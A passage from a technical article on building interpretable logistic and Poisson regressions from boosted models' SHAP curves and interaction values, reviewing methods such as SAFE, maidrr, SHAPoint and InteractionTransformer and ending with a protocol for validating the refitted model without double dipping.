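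They also scored copied curves against real outcomes. This table averages the AUC over their real datasets with a yes/no outcome and over four kinds of complex model, of which gradient boosting is one:

| Predictor | AUC |
|---|---|
| Linear model on the raw features | 0.883 |
| SHAP curves added up, with no fitted coefficients | 0.895 |
| A spline for every feature, fitted to the outcome | 0.900 |
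| The complex models themselves | 0.917 |

The SHAP curves closed about a third of the gap between the linear model and the complex ones, although Selbæk and Hammer computed them on the probability scale, which suits a logistic regression less well. Splines closed half of it without a boosted model. This weakens the case for spending a week reading dependence plots, since software can put a spline on every feature in seconds. The plots are still useful for keeping the model short. One of the datasets has 57 features, and a spline on each would mean a few hundred coefficients, most of them for features that could be given a straight line or left out with no loss.

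*ML + XAI -> Strong GLM* (2024), a post on Michael's and Christian's Blog, gives an example where a few changes let a simple model match boosted trees. The simple model is a Poisson regression, which adds up its terms on the log scale, and it predicts the number of claims on a million synthetic car-insurance policies. A plain version with six features had an average error (Poisson deviance) of 0.4362 on held-out policies, against 0.4332 for the boosted trees. The SHAP plots suggested dropping two features, putting a spline on the driver's age and adding one product term. With these changes, the regression was refitted to the claims and its error fell to 0.4330.

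The spline for age has seven degrees of freedom, so it alone adds more coefficients than dropping the two features removed. The post also warns that the gap rarely closes this easily, because its data were generated with a single interaction and real data usually contain many more.

### When the boosted model treats a feature additively

The curve is easiest to copy when the feature doesn't interact with other features. Mayer (2022), in *SHAP for additively modeled features in a boosted trees model*, proves that the SHAP dependence plot of such a feature differs from its partial dependence plot only by a vertical shift.

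The proof goes tree by tree. If a boosted model treats age additively, each of its trees either splits on age alone or doesn't split on age at all. In a tree that never uses age, the SHAP value of age is zero and the partial dependence on age is flat, so the two differ by a constant. In a tree that uses only age, no other feature contributes to the output, so the SHAP value of age is the tree's output minus a constant, and the partial dependence is the output itself. The shift for the whole model is the sum of these constant differences over all the trees.

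For the invented age curve, this means that if an analyst set every patient's age to 50 and averaged the predicted log-odds, then did the same for 75, the two averages would differ by exactly 0.9. The plot then shows how the model's prediction changes with age when everything else stays the same, and all patients of the same age have the same SHAP value. This requires both plots to be on the log-odds scale.

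The result holds for the path-dependent method as well as marginal SHAP. The path-dependent method went wrong with fever and cough because a single tree used both, which can't happen to a feature that never shares a tree with another. Even for ordinary boosted models, the choice of method may matter less for the shapes of curves than that example suggests. On their real datasets, Selbæk and Hammer found that curves from the two methods reproduced gradient boosting's predictions about equally well, with an R² of 0.814 for marginal SHAP and 0.813 for the path-dependent method.

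An analyst can make every feature additive by limiting each tree to one split, or make only chosen features additive by using interaction constraints, which XGBoost and LightGBM support. These constraints keep the chosen features out of trees that use others. Mayer demonstrates both methods on 82,017 synthetic claims for workplace injuries. In a model of 484 one-split trees, every SHAP plot runs exactly parallel to its partial dependence plot. Being a woman adds 0.32 to the logarithm of the expected cost, which raises the expected cost by about 38%. A second model lets most features interact but keeps sex and the date of the accident additive. In its SHAP plots, those two features still have clean curves, while the dots for the other features scatter.

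For the age example, the analyst could refit the boosted model with a constraint that prevents age from interacting with other features. If held-out AUC stays the same, age needs no product terms, and its SHAP curve in the refitted model has no vertical spread to average over.

### SAFE

Several methods turn curves into columns without anyone looking at a plot. Gosiewska, Lubon and colleagues (2019), in *SAFE ML*, introduced one of the best known, Surrogate Assisted Feature Extraction (SAFE). It uses partial dependence in place of SHAP, and it works in these steps:

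1. Fit a flexible model, such as a boosted one, which they call the surrogate.
2. For each numeric feature, compute the partial dependence curve and run a change-point algorithm on it. The algorithm, borrowed from the study of time series, looks for places where the level of the curve shifts, and a penalty on the number of cuts keeps it from marking every small step.
3. For each categorical feature, compute the average prediction for each category and merge the categories with similar averages.
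4. Replace every feature with yes/no columns for its bins or merged categories, and fit a logistic regression on those columns to the original outcome.

In simulated data, the outcome depended on a numeric feature, with jumps at −3 and 2.5, and on a categorical feature whose 40 categories formed three groups. SAFE cut the numeric feature into three bins and merged the 40 categories into three groups that almost matched the real ones. With these features, the regression's AUC rose from 0.897 to 0.989, above XGBoost's 0.982. But Gosiewska and colleagues used a single train/test split and chose the penalty by performance on the test rows, as they acknowledge, so their scores are somewhat too high.

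A larger test followed a year later. Gosiewska and Biecek (2020), in *Lifting Interpretability-Performance Trade-off via Automated Feature Engineering*, ran SAFE on 30 datasets with yes/no outcomes, each with ten train/test splits and a penalty set by a standard formula. These are some of the results with a tuned boosted model as the surrogate:

| AUC on test rows | Plain logistic regression | Boosted surrogate | Logistic regression after SAFE |
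|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 0.75 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| EEG eye state | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Phoneme | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Mozilla4 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| Scene | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.74 |

SAFE raised the regression's AUC on nine of the 30 datasets, left it unchanged to two decimals on six and lowered it on 15. The results depended heavily on the initial gap between the surrogate and plain regression. Where the surrogate led by at least 0.05, SAFE raised the AUC on five of six datasets and left it unchanged on the sixth. All 15 losses came from the other 24 datasets, where there was little to gain.

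Regression did worse on tic-tac-toe with SAFE's features. Each of the nine squares holds an X, an O or a blank, and plain regression could already predict the winner almost perfectly from these columns, so SAFE must have lost information when it replaced them. It probably merged two of the three entries on some squares, so no regression could tell them apart. An analyst working by hand would keep the raw columns and add new ones only where they improved the score.

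The surrogates in this benchmark were also limited, because every boosted model, tuned or not, used trees with one split and so could not learn interactions. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about how SAFE compares with boosting with deeper trees. On Mozilla4, the surrogate reached 0.97 using only a sum of curves, which a regression can also represent. Its whole advantage was therefore lost either in the binning or in the regression's fit to the bins.

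Gosiewska and Biecek report no significant loss of AUC between their three surrogates and the regressions that followed, with p-values of 0.458, 0.119 and 0.109. A high p-value can't establish that two methods are equal, and the Wilcoxon rank-sum test they used was poorly suited to finding a difference. It ignores which scores belong to the same dataset, so it can miss a small, consistent loss when scores range from about 0.5 to 1. When scores are matched by dataset, the regression after SAFE scored lower than the tuned surrogate on 22 datasets, the same on eight and higher on none. A sign test on those counts would give a p-value below one in a million.

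On one split of a German credit dataset, SAFE cut the number of coefficients from 49 to 25 while the AUC went from 0.78 to 0.79. In the shorter model, loans of 13 to 30 months add 0.58 to the log-odds compared with shorter loans, and loans of more than 30 months add 1.11. These columns are easy to explain, but moving from 30 to 31 months multiplies the odds by 1.7, while moving from 13 to 30 months leaves them unchanged. A hinge or a logarithm of the duration would avoid the jump and use one fewer coefficient.

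### Bins that take account of how common each value is

SAFE's change-point step works on the curve without regard to how many rows lie under each part of it. Henckaerts, Antonio and Côté (2020), in *When stakes are high*, deal with this in maidrr, a similar method for insurers. For each feature, it chooses the groups that minimise

Σ_q w_q (z_q − z̃_q)² + λ log(k)

Here z_q is the partial dependence at the feature's value q, z̃_q is the average over the group that contains q, w_q is the share of rows with that value, and k is the number of groups. Because of the weights, a spike over a handful of policyholders has little influence on the cuts. A larger λ gives fewer groups, and a feature that ends up with one group drops out of the model. The method tries many values of λ and keeps the one whose regression best predicts the actual claims in cross-validation.

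The bins are wide where the curve is flat and narrow where it is steep. In a Norwegian portfolio, 41 makes of car became 11 groups. On six insurance datasets, the resulting Poisson regressions, which also included some interactions, had an average error only 0.64% higher than that of the boosted models.

Henckaerts and colleagues compared the maidrr regression with two simple models trained to imitate the boosted model's predictions. The linear model's average error was 4.79% higher than the boosted model's, and the small decision tree's was 1.97% higher. The maidrr regression also reproduced the boosted model's predictions better on average than the two imitators did, even though it was fitted to the claims rather than to those predictions. This is some evidence for refitting to the outcome, but the imitators used the raw features, so the maidrr regression's advantage may come mostly from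 its bins and interactions. The comparison also lacks an ordinary Poisson regression fitted to the claims, which an insurer would otherwise use.

*Explainable Boosting Machine for Predicting Claim Severity and Frequency in Car Insurance* (2025) takes its bins from the curves of an EBM and then trains a regression on those bins. The curves have no spread because the EBM has no interactions.

### SHAPoint

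*SHAPoint* bins the SHAP values directly. After fitting XGBoost and ranking the features, with random columns as an optional check, it fits a small decision tree to each selected feature. The tree predicts the feature's SHAP value from the feature alone, so its splits fall where the dependence plot changes most. Each leaf becomes a bin. The bin with the lowest average SHAP value gets 0 points, and the others get points in proportion to how far their averages exceed it, rounded to whole numbers. Rows with a missing value fall into one of the leaves and get its points.

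The main example uses 70,000 patient records with 11 features to predict cardiovascular disease. With three features and up to four bins each, the score sheet is:

| Feature | Bins and points |
|---|---|
| Systolic blood pressure | up to 118.5: 0; up to 129.5: 2; up to 134.5: 5; above: 10 |
| Age | up to 42.5: 0; up to 54.4: 3; up to 60.8: 4; above: 6 |
| Cholesterol | normal: 0; above normal: 1; well above normal: 4 |

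A 58-year-old with a blood pressure of 140 and normal cholesterol scores 4 + 10 + 0 = 14 out of 20. On the test patients, the full XGBoost model had an AUC of 0.799 and this score sheet had 0.784. Losing 0.015 seems acceptable for a model that fits on a card, though clinicians would want rounder cut-offs than 54.4 years.

The points are copied from the SHAP values and never refitted to the outcome, so the sheet isn't a regression. It inherits the proportions that suited a model with 11 features, and the three that remain can't take over the work of the eight that left. A supplementary comparison with plain logistic regression, using repeated cross-validation, suggests that the method can cost accuracy:

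| AUC | SHAPoint | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular disease, 3 features | 0.788 | 0.782 |
| Intensive care, 3 features | 0.782 | 0.801 |
| Intensive care, 5 features | 0.823 | 0.854 |
| Intensive care, 10 features | 0.845 | 0.868 |

On the intensive-care data, a regression with no engineered columns ranked patients better by AUC than SHAPoint's points did. But SHAPoint scored about twice as high on the area under the precision-recall curve, which focuses on how many of the flagged patients are true cases. Such a large disagreement between two ranking measures is unusual, but the AUC figures alone are enough to make a refit worth trying.

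The refit is simple because the bins and the points can be chosen separately. SHAP values are a sensible basis for the bins because they show where a feature's effect changes after the trees have accounted for the other features. Binning on the raw outcome would mix in the other features' effects. Once the cut-offs are set, the analyst can turn the bins into yes/no columns, fit a logistic regression to the outcome, and round its coefficients to points. The score sheet has the same format, but its points reflect what three features can predict without the other eight.

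## Finding interactions and adding them as product terms

If deeper trees still beat one-split trees on held-out data, part of the boosted model's advantage comes from combinations of features, and adding more curves to the regression will not reproduce it. The analyst has to find the pairs that matter and build a column for each. SHAP interaction values, which credit part of a prediction to two features acting jointly, can cut hundreds of possible pairs down to a short list:

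1. Compute SHAP interaction values on the log-odds scale for a sample of held-out rows.
2. For each pair, add the two halves of the interaction in every row, then average the absolute size of this sum over the rows.
3. Rank the pairs by this average and plot the top few.
4. Choose a column for each convincing pair, such as a product or a separate slope for one group.
5. Refit the regression with the new columns, keeping both features' own terms.

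### Ranking the pairs

An average interaction is hard to judge on its own. In the earlier model with two yes/no features, A and B, it is 0.25, against 0.85 and 0.65 for the main effects. Johnsen, Riemer-Sørensen and colleagues (2021), in *A new method for exploring gene–gene and gene–environment interactions in GWAS*, compare each person's interaction with the size of all the contributions to that person's prediction:

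2|Φ_jk| / (|φ_0| + Σ_m |φ_m|)

Here Φ_jk is half the interaction between features j and k, φ_0 is the average prediction, and the φ_m are the SHAP values. For a row with A = B = 1, the result is 0.25/(0.75 + 0.975 + 0.775), or 10%. In their XGBoost models of obesity, fitted to genetic and lifestyle data from British adults, the strongest pair of features averaged only 0.1%.

Interaction values are slow to compute, so it is reasonable to start with the features that have the highest mean absolute SHAP values. A feature that matters only in combination with others can still rank highly, because its SHAP values include its share of the interactions. In *Age, Sex, and Waist-to-Height Ratio...*, Yáñez-Sepúlveda, Becerra-Patiño and colleagues (2026) studied hypertension in a Chilean health survey and computed interaction values for all 66 pairs of the 12 highest-ranked inputs, using 400 held-out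 participants. On the full held-out set, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.890 and a penalised logistic regression had 0.882, which left a gap of only 0.008 for product terms to close.

Type 1 diabetes is a more promising case. In *Genetic association and machine learning improve the prediction of type 1 diabetes*, McGrail, Sears and colleagues (2026) used 199 genetic variants and a few other inputs. Their boosted model had an AUC of 0.937, compared with 0.896 for a logistic regression on the same inputs. The top-ranked pair was a known interaction between two immune genes, which is some evidence that the ranking finds real interactions. In all, 154 pairs stood out from the background distribution of interaction values. McGrail and colleagues did not add these pairs to the regression, so we don't know how much of the gap they would close. Some of the gap may also be due to the very strong penalty on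 the regression's coefficients.

### Plotting a pair

Because SHAP credits half of an interaction to each feature, a dependence plot can slope in the opposite direction to the model's prediction. An example in *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) corresponds to the model x1 + x2 + 2·x1·x2. If both features have a mean of zero, the SHAP value of x1 is x1 + x1·x2 plus a constant. When x2 is −0.75, the SHAP value rises by 0.25 for each unit increase in x1, while the model's prediction falls by 0.5.

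Plotting the predictions themselves is safer. The analyst divides the rows into groups by the second feature, sets the first feature to a series of values, and averages the predicted log-odds within each group at each value. Parallel curves mean no interaction. If the curves spread apart steadily, a product term may fit.

These plots also separate patterns that have identical interaction values. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (2026) points out that a negative interaction can mean that two features substitute for each other or that one switches the other off. In this invented example, the numbers are additions to the log-odds:

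| | Neither | A only | B only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B are substitutes | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B switches A off | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The interaction is "both" minus "A only" minus "B only" plus "neither", which is −1 in each row. In the top row, A and B might be two blood tests for the same illness, and a single column for "either test positive" would be enough. In the bottom row, A might be a missed payment and B a guarantor who covers the loan, and the natural column is "missed payment and no guarantor".

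### Choosing the new column

The usual interaction term for two numeric features is their product, which lets the slope of one change by a fixed amount for each unit of the other. If the analyst replaced a feature with its logarithm or a hinge because of an earlier plot, the product should normally use the new column too.

When one of the features is a group, the product gives each group its own slope. For the lender, let "short" be 1 for borrowers with a credit history under two years:

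log-odds = β₀ + β₁ × missed + β₂ × short + β₃ × missed × short

Each missed payment adds β₁ for borrowers with long histories and β₁ + β₃ for those with short ones. The analyst can present the same model as two slopes, which a loan officer will find easier to read than a slope and a correction.

An indicator product equals 1 only when two conditions are both true, so it suits extra risk that appears suddenly. Genetics has examples, because a person can carry zero, one or two copies of a variant. McGrail and colleagues found that many of their top interactions looked multiplicative, but some may be dominant, where one copy is enough for the full effect, or recessive, where it takes two. For dominant or recessive effects, a column for "at least one copy" or "two copies" would work better than the number of copies.

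To check whether a product term fit the interaction between two variants, Johnsen and colleagues split people by their number of copies of one variant and fitted a separate logistic regression to each group. A product of copy numbers implies that the other variant's coefficient changes by the same amount with each extra copy. For their top-ranked pair it did not, so a product was the wrong form even if the interaction was real.

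Sometimes a ratio works better than any product. Suppose the risk of default jumps when a loan exceeds four times income, but the boosted model has loan and income only as separate columns. The trees have to approximate the sloping boundary with a staircase of splits, so the pair will rank high among the interactions. A column for the ratio can mark this boundary, but the product of loan and income cannot, because it is largest when both are large.

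The features' own terms should stay in the regression even if their coefficients look small. Including missed × history but not missed payments alone forces the effect of missed payments to be zero when the history is zero years long. Measuring history from a different starting point would also change the model's predictions.

### Centring and reading the coefficients

Adding a product changes the meaning of the other coefficients. Take an invented version of the lender's model, with credit history in years:

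log-odds = −3 + 1.0 × missed − 0.05 × history − 0.03 × missed × history

The coefficient of 1.0 is the effect of a missed payment for someone with no credit history at all. Few borrowers may fit that description. Centring, which means subtracting each feature's mean before multiplying, gives a more useful number. If borrowers average half a missed payment and ten years of history, the same model becomes

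log-odds = −3.15 + 0.7 × (missed − 0.5) − 0.065 × (history − 10) − 0.03 × (missed − 0.5) × (history − 10)

Now 0.7 is the effect of a missed payment for a borrower with an average history. The product's coefficient is still −0.03, the change in that effect for each additional year:

| Credit history | Effect of one missed payment on log-odds | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0 years | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| 10 years | 0.7 | 2.0 |
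| 20 years | 0.4 | 1.5 |

A table like this is probably the best way to present the interaction, because −0.03 means little to most readers.

Analysts often centre features to reduce the correlation between a product and its parts. In *Testosterone and Cortisol Jointly Predict the Ambiguity Premium in an Ellsberg-Urns Experiment*, centring lowered the variance inflation factor of a product of two hormone levels from 48 to 1. This factor measures how much correlation with the other columns increases the variance of a coefficient. In an ordinary regression, however, centring leaves the predictions, the product's coefficient and its standard error unchanged, so the lower factor does not mean that the product's coefficient is estimated more precisely. *To interact or not to interact* describes a persistent misconception about collinearity in interaction models. Centring does affect the result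 of a regression with a lasso or ridge penalty, because it changes the coefficients that the penalty acts on.

### How much of the gap product terms close

Levy and O'Malley (2020), in *Don't dismiss logistic regression*, tested the procedure on hundreds of datasets, though they explained a random forest instead of a boosted model. Their software, InteractionTransformer, fits the forest to the training rows, adds up the SHAP interaction values for each pair of features, and appends the products of the top pairs to the data. They call a logistic regression fitted to the extended data the hybrid.

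They began with 556 datasets with yes/no outcomes. The forest had an average AUC of 0.87 on these, and logistic regression had 0.81. They then kept the 277 datasets that had 5 to 110 variables and 50 to 2,500 rows, a range typical of medical studies. The forest averaged 0.86 on this subset, and logistic regression averaged 0.78.

Levy and O'Malley compared the hybrid's gain over plain regression with the forest's gain, and fitted a line to the 277 points:

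hybrid's gain = 0.26 × forest's gain − 0.01

When the forest's lead was larger, the hybrid's gain grew by only about a quarter as much. The line's intercept is −0.01, so the typical gain was less than a quarter of the lead. At the forest's average lead of 0.077, the line predicts a gain of about 0.01. The points were widely scattered, with a correlation of 0.56, so some datasets gained much more than others.

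One likely reason for the modest gain is that InteractionTransformer adds only products, while a forest also learns curves and thresholds. Levy and O'Malley suggest combining it with SAFE, which supplies both. The average is therefore better evidence about adding products to raw features than about adding them after the analyst has modeled the curves.

The hybrid beat the forest on 61 of the 277 datasets, although plain regression may already have beaten the forest on some of those. The hybrid and the forest performed similarly on another selection of 37 datasets. The hybrid had done unusually well on these given the size of the forest's lead over plain regression, so they do not show how often the hybrid matches the forest. Across all 277 datasets, a lasso regression given every pairwise product performed about as well as the hybrid. An analyst with few enough features to build every product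 can therefore search for interactions without trees.

Two case studies show the range of results:

| AUC on held-out data | Gene interactions | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.47 | 0.83 |
| Random forest | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Hybrid | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| Lasso on all pairs | 0.77 | not reported |

In the gene data, the outcome depended on combinations of genes, and a regression on the separate genes did no better than guessing. Four pairs had far higher SHAP interaction scores than the rest. With the extracted products, the regression outperformed the forest, perhaps because it could estimate each product's effect from all the rows at once. The lasso did worse and was harder to interpret. Its ten largest odds ratios were all for products.

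For diabetes, the regression and the forest performed equally well before any product terms were added. A ranking of interactions always has a top pair, even when no interaction is worth adding. Here the top pair was BMI and plasma glucose, but the added terms were not statistically significant and the AUC did not change.

### How reliably SHAP identifies an interaction

Orsini, Moore and Wolk (2022), in *Interaction Analysis Based on Shapley Values and Extreme Gradient Boosting*, simulated an interaction of known size. They used the characteristics of 47,770 Swedish adults and made a healthy diet reduce mortality more for women than for men. In each of three scenarios, they generated 1,000 datasets and analysed them with XGBoost and with a logistic regression that included the diet × sex product:

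| Odds ratio for a healthy diet (men, women) | Regression test detects the interaction | Regression gets the direction right | SHAP gets the direction right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75, 0.70 | 28% | 93% | 86% |
| 0.75, 0.65 | 83% | 100% | 99% |
| 0.75, 0.60 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The study did not test whether differences in SHAP values were too large to be chance, so it has no detection rate for SHAP. The rates of 28%, 83% and 100% are for the regression's test, although the paper's conclusion refers to the ability of SHAP values to detect an interaction. The simulation shows that SHAP usually gets the direction of the interaction right, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. The regression had the advantage of containing exactly the right term, but Orsini and colleagues also specified which pair the SHAP analysis should examine. Finding that pair among hundreds would be harder.

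In the real data, the regression's odds ratios were 0.75 for men and 0.70 for women (p = 0.156 for the difference). The ratios from SHAP values were 0.74 and 0.72, a difference about 40% as large on the log scale. A smaller difference is expected because SHAP assigns half of the interaction to sex. XGBoost also had a lower AUC than the regression (0.74 against 0.80), so an analyst who compared the models first would have had no reason to look for product terms.

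Johnsen and colleagues took the four top-ranked pairs from their search and tested each as a product term in a logistic regression. On the data they had used for the ranking, the p-values ranged from 0.25 to 0.85. With all 173,468 unrelated participants, the p-value for the product of a gene variant and sex fell to 0.00004, but another pair's was still 0.71, and they think that pair may well be a false positive. *Machine Learning–Based Predictive Modeling of Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* also tests products, in linear regressions, because SHAP interaction values have no formal test. Tests like these need to account for the number of pairs searched.

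SHAP can also rank the wrong pairs first. In simulations in *Provable Recovery of Locally Important Signed Features and Interactions from Random Forest* (2025), TreeSHAP's interaction scores failed to identify the true interactions behind individual predictions, but the paper's own method succeeded. An analyst choosing regression terms averages the scores over many rows, which may make them more reliable, but the result is a good reason to try several pairs instead of only the first.

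### Correlated features and missing curves

Correlation can make a pair look as if it interacts when only one of its members does. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (2023) uses this formula, in which x2 and x3 are correlated:

y = x1 + x2 + x3 − 2·x1·x2

The trees may split on x3 where they should split on x2, which makes x1 and x3 appear to interact. The same error can occur in the regression. Suppose all three features have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, x1 is independent of the others, and x2 and x3 have a correlation of 0.8. If the analyst adds x1·x3 but not x1·x2, the coefficient of x1·x3 will be about −1.6, although its true value is zero. If the analyst adds both products, that coefficient will fall to about zero. When several top pairs share one feature and their other members are correlated, the analyst should therefore include their products in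 the same regression.

*Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008) proposes discouraging false interactions while the trees grow. Its splitting criterion gives a bonus to a feature that the tree has already used on the same path, so two correlated features end up in the same rule less often. A bonus that is too large would also keep out genuine interactions.

Leaving a curved effect out of a model can also create a false interaction. If two standard normal features have a correlation of 0.6, the square of one has a correlation of 0.73 with their product. A regression that omits a needed squared term will therefore give the product a sizeable coefficient. *Discretizing continuous variables in nutrition and obesity research* describes a real study in which leaving out a squared term would have produced a false interaction. The analyst should add the curved terms first and then check whether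 the product still improves the model.

Thresholds carry a similar risk, as *Spurious interaction as a result of categorization* shows. Suppose risk rises steadily with age and blood pressure, with no interaction, and the analyst replaces both with indicators for high values. Among patients below the age threshold, those with high blood pressure tend to be older, so the blood-pressure indicator picks up part of the effect of age. Above the threshold, the range of ages is narrower and the indicator picks up less, so high blood pressure seems to matter more for younger patients. This false interaction grows relative to the main effects as the cut-offs rise, even when age and blood pressure are only moderately correlated. Keeping both as numeric columns alongside the indicators removes most of the problem.

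### Interactions that depend on the scale

Whether two features interact depends on the scale of the model's output. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) shows with formulas that features whose effects add up in log-odds can still interact on the probability scale.

An interaction can also be present in log-odds but absent in probabilities. Suppose the probability of default is 10% with neither of two risk factors, 30% with either one, and 50% with both. Each factor adds 20 percentage points whether or not the other is present, so SHAP values computed on probabilities show no interaction. The corresponding log-odds are −2.20, −0.85 and 0. The first factor adds 1.35 and the second adds only 0.85, so a logistic regression needs a product term with a coefficient of −0.50 to match the probabilities. An analyst who ranked pairs on the probability scale would miss this term.

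A product term in a logistic regression measures how one feature changes another's odds ratio. Someone deciding where to send a limited number of nurses may care more about how many additional deaths two risk factors cause together, and should compare predicted probabilities instead.

### Three-way interactions

A pairwise ranking spreads a three-way interaction over its pairs instead of showing it separately. With independent features, the total for each pair includes half of any three-way interaction that involves both features. If all three pairs among three features rank near the top, there may be a three-way interaction among them.

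Suppose the log-odds rise by 2 only when a borrower has missed payments, a short history and a large loan, and that each condition independently has a 50% chance of being true. A model with the three single terms and their three pairwise products can come within 0.25 of the correct log-odds for every borrower, so obscuring the pattern is a bigger drawback than the lost accuracy. A single column indicating that all three conditions are true gives the exact log-odds with one coefficient instead of six.

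*Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) gives an algorithm for computing Shapley interactions of any order for tree ensembles. The amount of computation rises quickly with the order. With 20 features there are 190 pairs and 1,140 trios, and computing all the trios takes roughly nine times as many steps as computing all the pairs. For one applicant in the German credit data, the model's interactions weakened at around five features and were close to zero beyond that. Few people would want to interpret a five-way term in a regression, so if trios matter a great deal, a different kind of model may be better.

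### Pairs that no product can represent

For some strongly interacting pairs, a product term does not help. In a model of Californian house prices, Muschalik and colleagues found that most of latitude's attribution for one house came from its interaction with longitude. The exact location matters, so a column for the region is more useful than the product of latitude and longitude, which cannot pick out a stretch of coast.

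Heiß, Herbinger and colleagues (2026), in *SAILS*, developed a method for sorting interactions by whether a product fits. It does not use SHAP values. The analyst picks one feature, say x1, and divides its range into intervals. For each row, the method measures how steeply the prediction changes as x1 moves across its interval. Within an interval, nearly all the variation in this slope must come from interactions, so the method fits a curve showing how the slope depends on each other feature. It then compares the curves from different intervals:

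| Curves across the intervals of x1 | Example | Column for the regression |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | x1·x2² | x1 times a transformed x2 |
| Same shape, different size | x1²·exp(x3) | Transformed x1 times a transformed x3 |
| Different shapes | sin(π·x1·x4) | No single product fits |

Two scores measure how well a single curve accounts for all the intervals, with and without rescaling. Heiß and colleagues accept a form if its score is at least 0.9. In simulations with independent features and only two-way interactions, the scores separated the types perfectly. Strong correlation or complicated three-way effects made the method miss real products, but it rarely reported false ones, so a positive result is more trustworthy than a negative one. So far the method covers only numeric outcomes. Applying it to a boosted classifier's log-odds seems a natural extension, but Heiß and colleagues leave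 classification to future work.

They also applied it to an XGBoost model of hourly electricity use in Tetouan, Morocco, which had an R² of 0.92 on held-out data. Solar radiation interacted with all six of the other features, but none of the six pairs passed as a product. Wind speed came closest, with a score of 0.889. The interaction with hour of the day shows why multiplication fails. Consumption was higher when radiation was low during the day, under an overcast sky, and when it was intermediate in the evening, at dusk. High radiation made almost no difference. A linear regression could approximate this with separate hourly curves for low, intermediate and high radiation, but it would need many more coefficients.

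## Refitting and testing the simple model

The analyst now refits the regression with the new columns, such as a hinge for age or a product of missed payments and short credit history. Standard software prints a p-value and a confidence interval for each column. The formulas for these assume that the analyst chose the columns before looking at the outcomes, but here the analyst chose them using SHAP values from a model trained on those outcomes.

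### Why the outcome has already been used once

The boosted model learned its curves and interactions from the outcomes in the sample, so fitting a regression to the same sample can't confirm them. Suppose that, by chance, borrowers with short histories and missed payments defaulted unusually often. The trees pick up the excess, the SHAP interaction values show it, and the analyst adds the product of the two features to the regression. The product then looks significant because the regression is fitted to the same borrowers, with the same excess of defaults.

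Ten features give 10 × 9/2 = 45 pairs. If the outcome is pure noise and the analyst tests the product of each pair at the 5% level, the chance that at least one looks significant is 1 − 0.95^45, or about 90%, assuming independent tests. On average, about two do. The smallest of the 45 p-values is below 0.015 about half the time. With 30 features, about 22 of the 435 pairs would look significant by chance.

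Dividing the 5% level by 45 (the Bonferroni correction) accounts for this search if the analyst considered only those 45 products. It doesn't account for the bends and thresholds the analyst looked for in the dependence plots, because nobody counted them.

Ranking features by SHAP first does not prevent false positives if you then test them on the same rows. Spadaccini, Fokkema and van de Wiel (2025), in *Discovery and inference beyond linearity for epidemiological data*, simulated 100 datasets of 1,000 rows, each with five features that affected the outcome and 25 that were noise. They fitted XGBoost to each dataset, kept the eight features with the highest mean absolute SHAP, and tested those eight in a linear regression on the same rows. The ranking kept the real features 491 times out of a possible 500. Noise features filled the other 309 of the 800 places, and 68 of them (22%) were significant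 at the 5% level.

Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, call this reuse of data "double dipping" and measured what it does to confidence intervals. This table shows how often ordinary 90% intervals contained the true value in 2,000 simulated datasets for each setting:

| What the analyst picked from the data | No signal | Medium signal | Strong signal |
|---|---|---|---|
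| The largest of several estimates | 1% | 78% | 89% |
| The average outcome in a group found by a regression tree | 36% | 89% | 91% |

The tree example most closely resembles taking a threshold from a boosted model. Double dipping does little harm when an effect is so strong that almost any sample would have led to the same choice. The intervals are least trustworthy for faint bumps and weak interactions, where analysts most want them.

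### What it does to test scores

Scores on test rows are also too high if the analyst designs the terms on all the rows and splits the data afterwards. Three biomedical studies measured this effect. In *Urinary extracellular vesicle microRNA profiles and prostate cancer biopsy outcome*, selecting features on all 465 records before cross-validation raised the AUC by about 0.041. *A leakage-controlled multi-compartment benchmark of fluid biomarkers* reports that the same mistake had raised an earlier estimate from 0.737 to 0.773. The largest difference is in *Integrative Transcriptomics and Machine Learning Nominate IL15- and PPP2R1A-Centered Programs in PTSD*, where a model had an AUC of 0.690 with 29 genes chosen in advance from the same data, but only 0.593 when genes were selected within each fold.

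All three studies selected from large sets of molecules, so an analyst with 30 columns should probably expect less inflation. But even with 30 columns, there are hundreds of pairs and many possible thresholds to choose from.

### A protocol

1. Set aside rows for the final test before plotting anything. If the model will score future cases, use the most recent rows.
2. Use only the remaining rows for every step that depends on the outcome: tuning the boosted model, computing SHAP values to rank features, and choosing thresholds and pairs.
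3. If a program makes all the choices, repeat the whole design inside every cross-validation fold or bootstrap sample.
4. If a person makes the choices, keep a separate sample of rows for p-values and confidence intervals.
5. Decide in advance how many rounds of revision to allow, perhaps three, and stop there.
6. Score the finished regression once on the final test rows and report the result.

When the design is automatic, *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* recommends the bootstrap because it tests both the model and the process of building it. A bootstrap sample has as many rows as the original data, drawn at random with replacement. The program repeats the full design on each sample and scores the resulting regression on both that sample and the original rows. Suppose the average AUC is 0.81 on the bootstrap samples and 0.78 on the original rows. The difference of 0.03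 is the *optimism*. If the regression designed on the original data had an AUC of 0.80 on that data, subtracting the optimism gives a corrected AUC of 0.77.

A resampling test must repeat, in each sample, every step that used the outcome. *Derivation of a novel risk assessment model of venous thromboembolism* did this in 1,000 samples, regrowing its decision trees and re-estimating its logistic coefficients each time. Its data had 680 patients with blood clots, so a 75/25 split would have left only about 170 of them for validation.

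Guides to clinical models often advise against a single random split for this reason. *Developing clinical prediction models* adds that such a split tempts researchers to split again until they like the result, and *Combining Missing Data Imputation and Internal Validation in Clinical Risk Prediction Models* recommends resampling unless the dataset is unusually large. But this advice assumes that a program can repeat the design, so a single split is still worth using, despite its drawbacks, when terms are designed by hand. The alternative is to turn the judgement into a rule, as SAFE does with its change-point algorithm, and reapply the rule in each bootstrap sample.

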